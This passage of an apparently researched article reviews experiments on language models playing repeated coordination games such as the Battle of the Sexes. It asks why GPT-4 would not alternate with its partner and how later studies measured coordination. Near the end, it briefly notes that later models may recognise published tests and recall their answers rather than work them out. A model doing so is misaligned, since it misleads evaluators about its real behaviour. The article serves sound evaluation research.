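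Akata and colleagues then combined the two tasks by asking GPT-4, before each move, to predict what its partner would do and consider the possible actions and their outcomes. They call this social chain-of-thought prompting, after chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5. A player who insists for four rounds and then takes turns with this partner earns 71 points, compared with 50 for insisting throughout.

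In the preprint, alternation starts in round 6. The two versions may describe the same behaviour, because round 5 was GPT-4's turn to get its preferred option, so round 6 was the first round in which alternating would look different from insisting on that option.

### Playing with people

Akata and colleagues next had 195 people play the Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds each. The participants knew that their partner might be a person or a program, but all of them played GPT-4. Some played the ordinary version in both games, and the rest played the version that predicts before it acts. All participants earned a small bonus for each point.

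In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated significantly more often with the predicting version and scored significantly more points. They were also more likely to believe it was human. In the prisoner's dilemma, the predicting version led to slightly more mutual cooperation but made no significant difference to people's scores.

These measures don't establish that people and GPT-4 took turns. A person gains 7 or 10 points from every additional coordinated round, so scores rise with coordination even if GPT-4 always gets its favourite. A person who always yields can earn at most 70 points, while one who takes turns from the start would earn 85. Telling these patterns apart requires knowing who got their favourite in each coordinated round. The experiment also didn't include pairs of people playing each other, so it can't show whether the predicting version was as good a partner as another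 person would have been.

### What studies of later models measured

Later studies used the same payoffs but mostly recorded whether the two players chose the same option. Like efficiency, this measure can't distinguish dominance from turn-taking. Two models can also score well on it by choosing whichever option the prompt lists first, regardless of the payoffs. Akata and colleagues excluded several small models for doing this more than 95% of the time. If two such models were given the options in the same order, they would match in at least 90% of rounds.

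FAIRGAME is a program for running games between language models in different languages. In February 2025, Buscemi and colleagues used it to test Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an OpenAI model listed as GPT-4o in their results but as GPT-4 in their list of versions. Each model played ten-round games against itself in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. The researchers instructed each player to be either "cooperative" or "selfish", without revealing its partner's instruction.

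All four models matched more often as the game went on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched more often than the others from the first round and almost always by the last. The OpenAI model went from mostly mismatching to moderate coordination, Mistral Large still mismatched fairly often at the end, and Llama remained largely uncoordinated. Coordination fell sharply when players received the selfish instruction, and it was higher in French than in the other languages for every model.

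This experiment measured whether players coordinated but not whether they alternated, so Claude's near-perfect matching could come from taking turns or from always choosing the same option. The round-by-round averages also combine pairs with different instructions. One cooperative and one selfish player might easily settle into dominance, while two selfish players might both insist on their preferred option and earn nothing. A model's average therefore depends partly on how strongly it follows the instruction to be selfish.

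Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, then tested whether messages would help. Before every round, each player could send one message that both would see before choosing. The study used GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese.

Messages made people in Tasmania much more likely to take turns, but they reduced coordination between the language models. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o went from almost no coordination to moderate coordination without messages, but improved only slightly with them. Llama 4 Maverick improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them, although in Vietnamese it earned as much or more when it could communicate. The size of these effects is uncertain because the results varied widely between runs, and Buscemi and colleagues ran far fewer games of the Battle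 of the Sexes than of the prisoner's dilemma.

In repeated games in English, GPT-4o's messages averaged about 500 characters and Llama's nearly 700. Buscemi and colleagues counted words and measured length, but they did not record how often a player proposed taking turns or kept to such a proposal. The failures may have happened because both players politely offered to give way and then did so, which earns nothing. Checking this would require comparing the messages with the moves that followed.

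This study did not measure alternation either. Its main score for the Battle of the Sexes is the two players' combined reward, which is 17 in every coordinated round, whichever player is favoured. Buscemi and colleagues point out that consistently choosing one player's favourite can be a sign of dominance, but neither the combined reward nor the rate of matching shows whether players do this.

The broadest comparison, from April 2026, is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). It tested 25 models from seven developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games. The Battle of the Sexes had the same payoffs as in the GPT-4 experiment, and one of the scripted partners alternated. The models could write out their reasoning before choosing, which GPT-4 could not do in its standard test. The design was therefore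 well suited to testing whether later models would take turns with a partner that alternated.

However, the article does not report how often they did. It gives each model an overall coordination score, and these scores range only from 0.62 to 0.85 across the 25 models. Affonso concludes that models from different developers have converged on similar coordination behaviour. But the score combines the Battle of the Sexes with other games, including matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by mismatching. Two players who randomise correctly in matching pennies match half the time, so a score below 1 does not necessarily mean that a model coordinates badly. Two models with the same score could also play the Battle of the Sexes differently, with one taking turns and the other dominating.

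Affonso also calculated how often each model chose its preferred option. Together with the rate of matching, this would show how a model responds to the alternating partner, provided both rates come from games with that partner alone. As in the table above, a stubborn model would match half the time and choose its preferred option every time, while a model that took turns would match every time and choose its preferred option half the time. But if the rates are averaged across partners, a model that matches one partner that always chooses football and another that always chooses ballet also gets 100% for matching and 50% for choosing its preferred option, without taking turns.

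Affonso has published the round-by-round choices, so other researchers could calculate these rates. The figures for the nine most advanced models would be imprecise, because each played only one game against each scripted partner in each version of the Battle of the Sexes. None of those nine is among the three that Affonso lists as "thinking" models, which generate separate reasoning before their visible answer.

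For Chicken, Affonso measured only how often a model took the risky option of going straight. 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. If this index is the share of rounds in which a model went straight, those models can't have taken turns regularly, because a player who alternates goes straight half the time. They might have yielded together or let a partner dominate. The article doesn't list the payoffs, so it is unclear whether alternating would have earned more than yielding together.

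None of these studies reports an alternation rate for a 2026 reasoning model in the repeated Battle of the Sexes or Chicken. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* comes closer, but its prompt described the cooperative pattern, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have found or chosen that pattern themselves.

### Why GPT-4 predicted the pattern but didn't join it

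A player who cares only about its own points should take turns with a partner who alternates, because taking turns earns 85 points and always choosing its own preferred option earns 50. Ordinary selfishness therefore doesn't explain GPT-4's choices in this game, although it does explain them in the prisoner's dilemma. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner in that game would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

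People sometimes insist out of turn because they hope the partner will give in for good. This could have made sense for GPT-4 in round 4, when insisting would lose it 7 points but gain it 3 in each of rounds 6, 8 and 10 if the partner then gave in. In round 6, insisting would lose 7 points to gain at most 6, because the partner had only two turns left after that. GPT-4 still insisted in round 10, when it had nothing left to gain. In further tests, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 didn't adjust its play in the last round or when they changed the chance that the game would continue. GPT-4 therefore doesn't seem to have been insisting as part of a plan.

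Sibly and colleagues describe a competitive player who can't bear to earn less than the partner in any round. Such a player would behave exactly as GPT-4 did. When the partner chooses ballet, yielding gives the player 7 and the partner 10, while insisting gives both 0. GPT-4 insisted throughout and finished 15 points ahead. But predicting that the partner will choose ballet should not make a competitive player yield, because yielding would still mean earning less in that round. GPT-4 did yield once it had to predict first, which counts against this explanation, unless the new prompt also made it less competitive.

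A lack of skill is a more plausible explanation if predicting the partner's move and using that prediction are treated as separate skills. GPT-4 could predict the move when asked. To use the prediction, it also had to work out its best response, and the standard prompt required an immediate one-letter answer. It may have failed because it could not connect the two steps without writing them down. If so, later models that reason before they answer should have less trouble with an alternating partner.

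The request for a prediction may also have helped by drawing attention to the partner or suggesting that the partner's wishes mattered. A hint about the other player changed GPT-4's behavior in the prisoner's dilemma too. It normally never cooperated again after a single defection, but it resumed cooperating when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The social prompt changed several things at once, so it's unclear which of them made it work.

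Two changes to the experiment would help distinguish between these explanations. The first would let the model write before it moves, for example by restating the rules, without mentioning the partner's next move. The second would keep the standard prompt but give both players 7 when they meet at the ballet, so that the model no longer gets less than its partner when it yields. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

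| Explanation | Writes first, partner not mentioned | Both earn 7 at the ballet |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs room to work out its best response | Takes turns | Insists |
| The model avoids earning less than its partner | Insists | Takes turns |
| The question about the partner changes its behaviour | Insists | Insists |

Researchers could also put the correct prediction in the prompt and ask for an immediate answer. If the model then yielded on the partner's turns, this would show that it could already choose the right response but had trouble making the prediction while playing.

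More reasoning doesn't always improve coordination. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the same answer as an unseen partner on questions with several possible answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, did no better when they reasoned for longer, and sometimes did worse. The larger one often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the order was random. These were single choices, so the models had no earlier rounds to learn from. Reasoning may help more with an alternating partner, whose next move can be predicted from earlier rounds, than between two models that haven't yet settled who gets the better outcome first.

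Later models may also recognise the test. Buscemi and colleagues tried to hide the prisoner's dilemma in a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, but the models still identified the game. The GPT-4 experiment has been public since 2023, and Affonso reused its payoffs and the form of its prompt. A model that now takes turns with the alternating partner might be working out a response or repeating what it has read about the game. Using new payoffs and an unfamiliar schedule, such as two turns for one player and then one for the other, would make recall a less likely explanation.

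As with a high score in Melting Pot, taking turns with every partner that alternates would not show that a model is willing to share, since doing so also earns it the most points. Testing willingness to share requires a partner that gives way if the model keeps insisting on its preferred option but takes turns if the model offers to. With payoffs of 10 and 7, the model could then earn up to 100 points in ten rounds by dominating, leaving the partner with 70, or take turns so that each earned 85.
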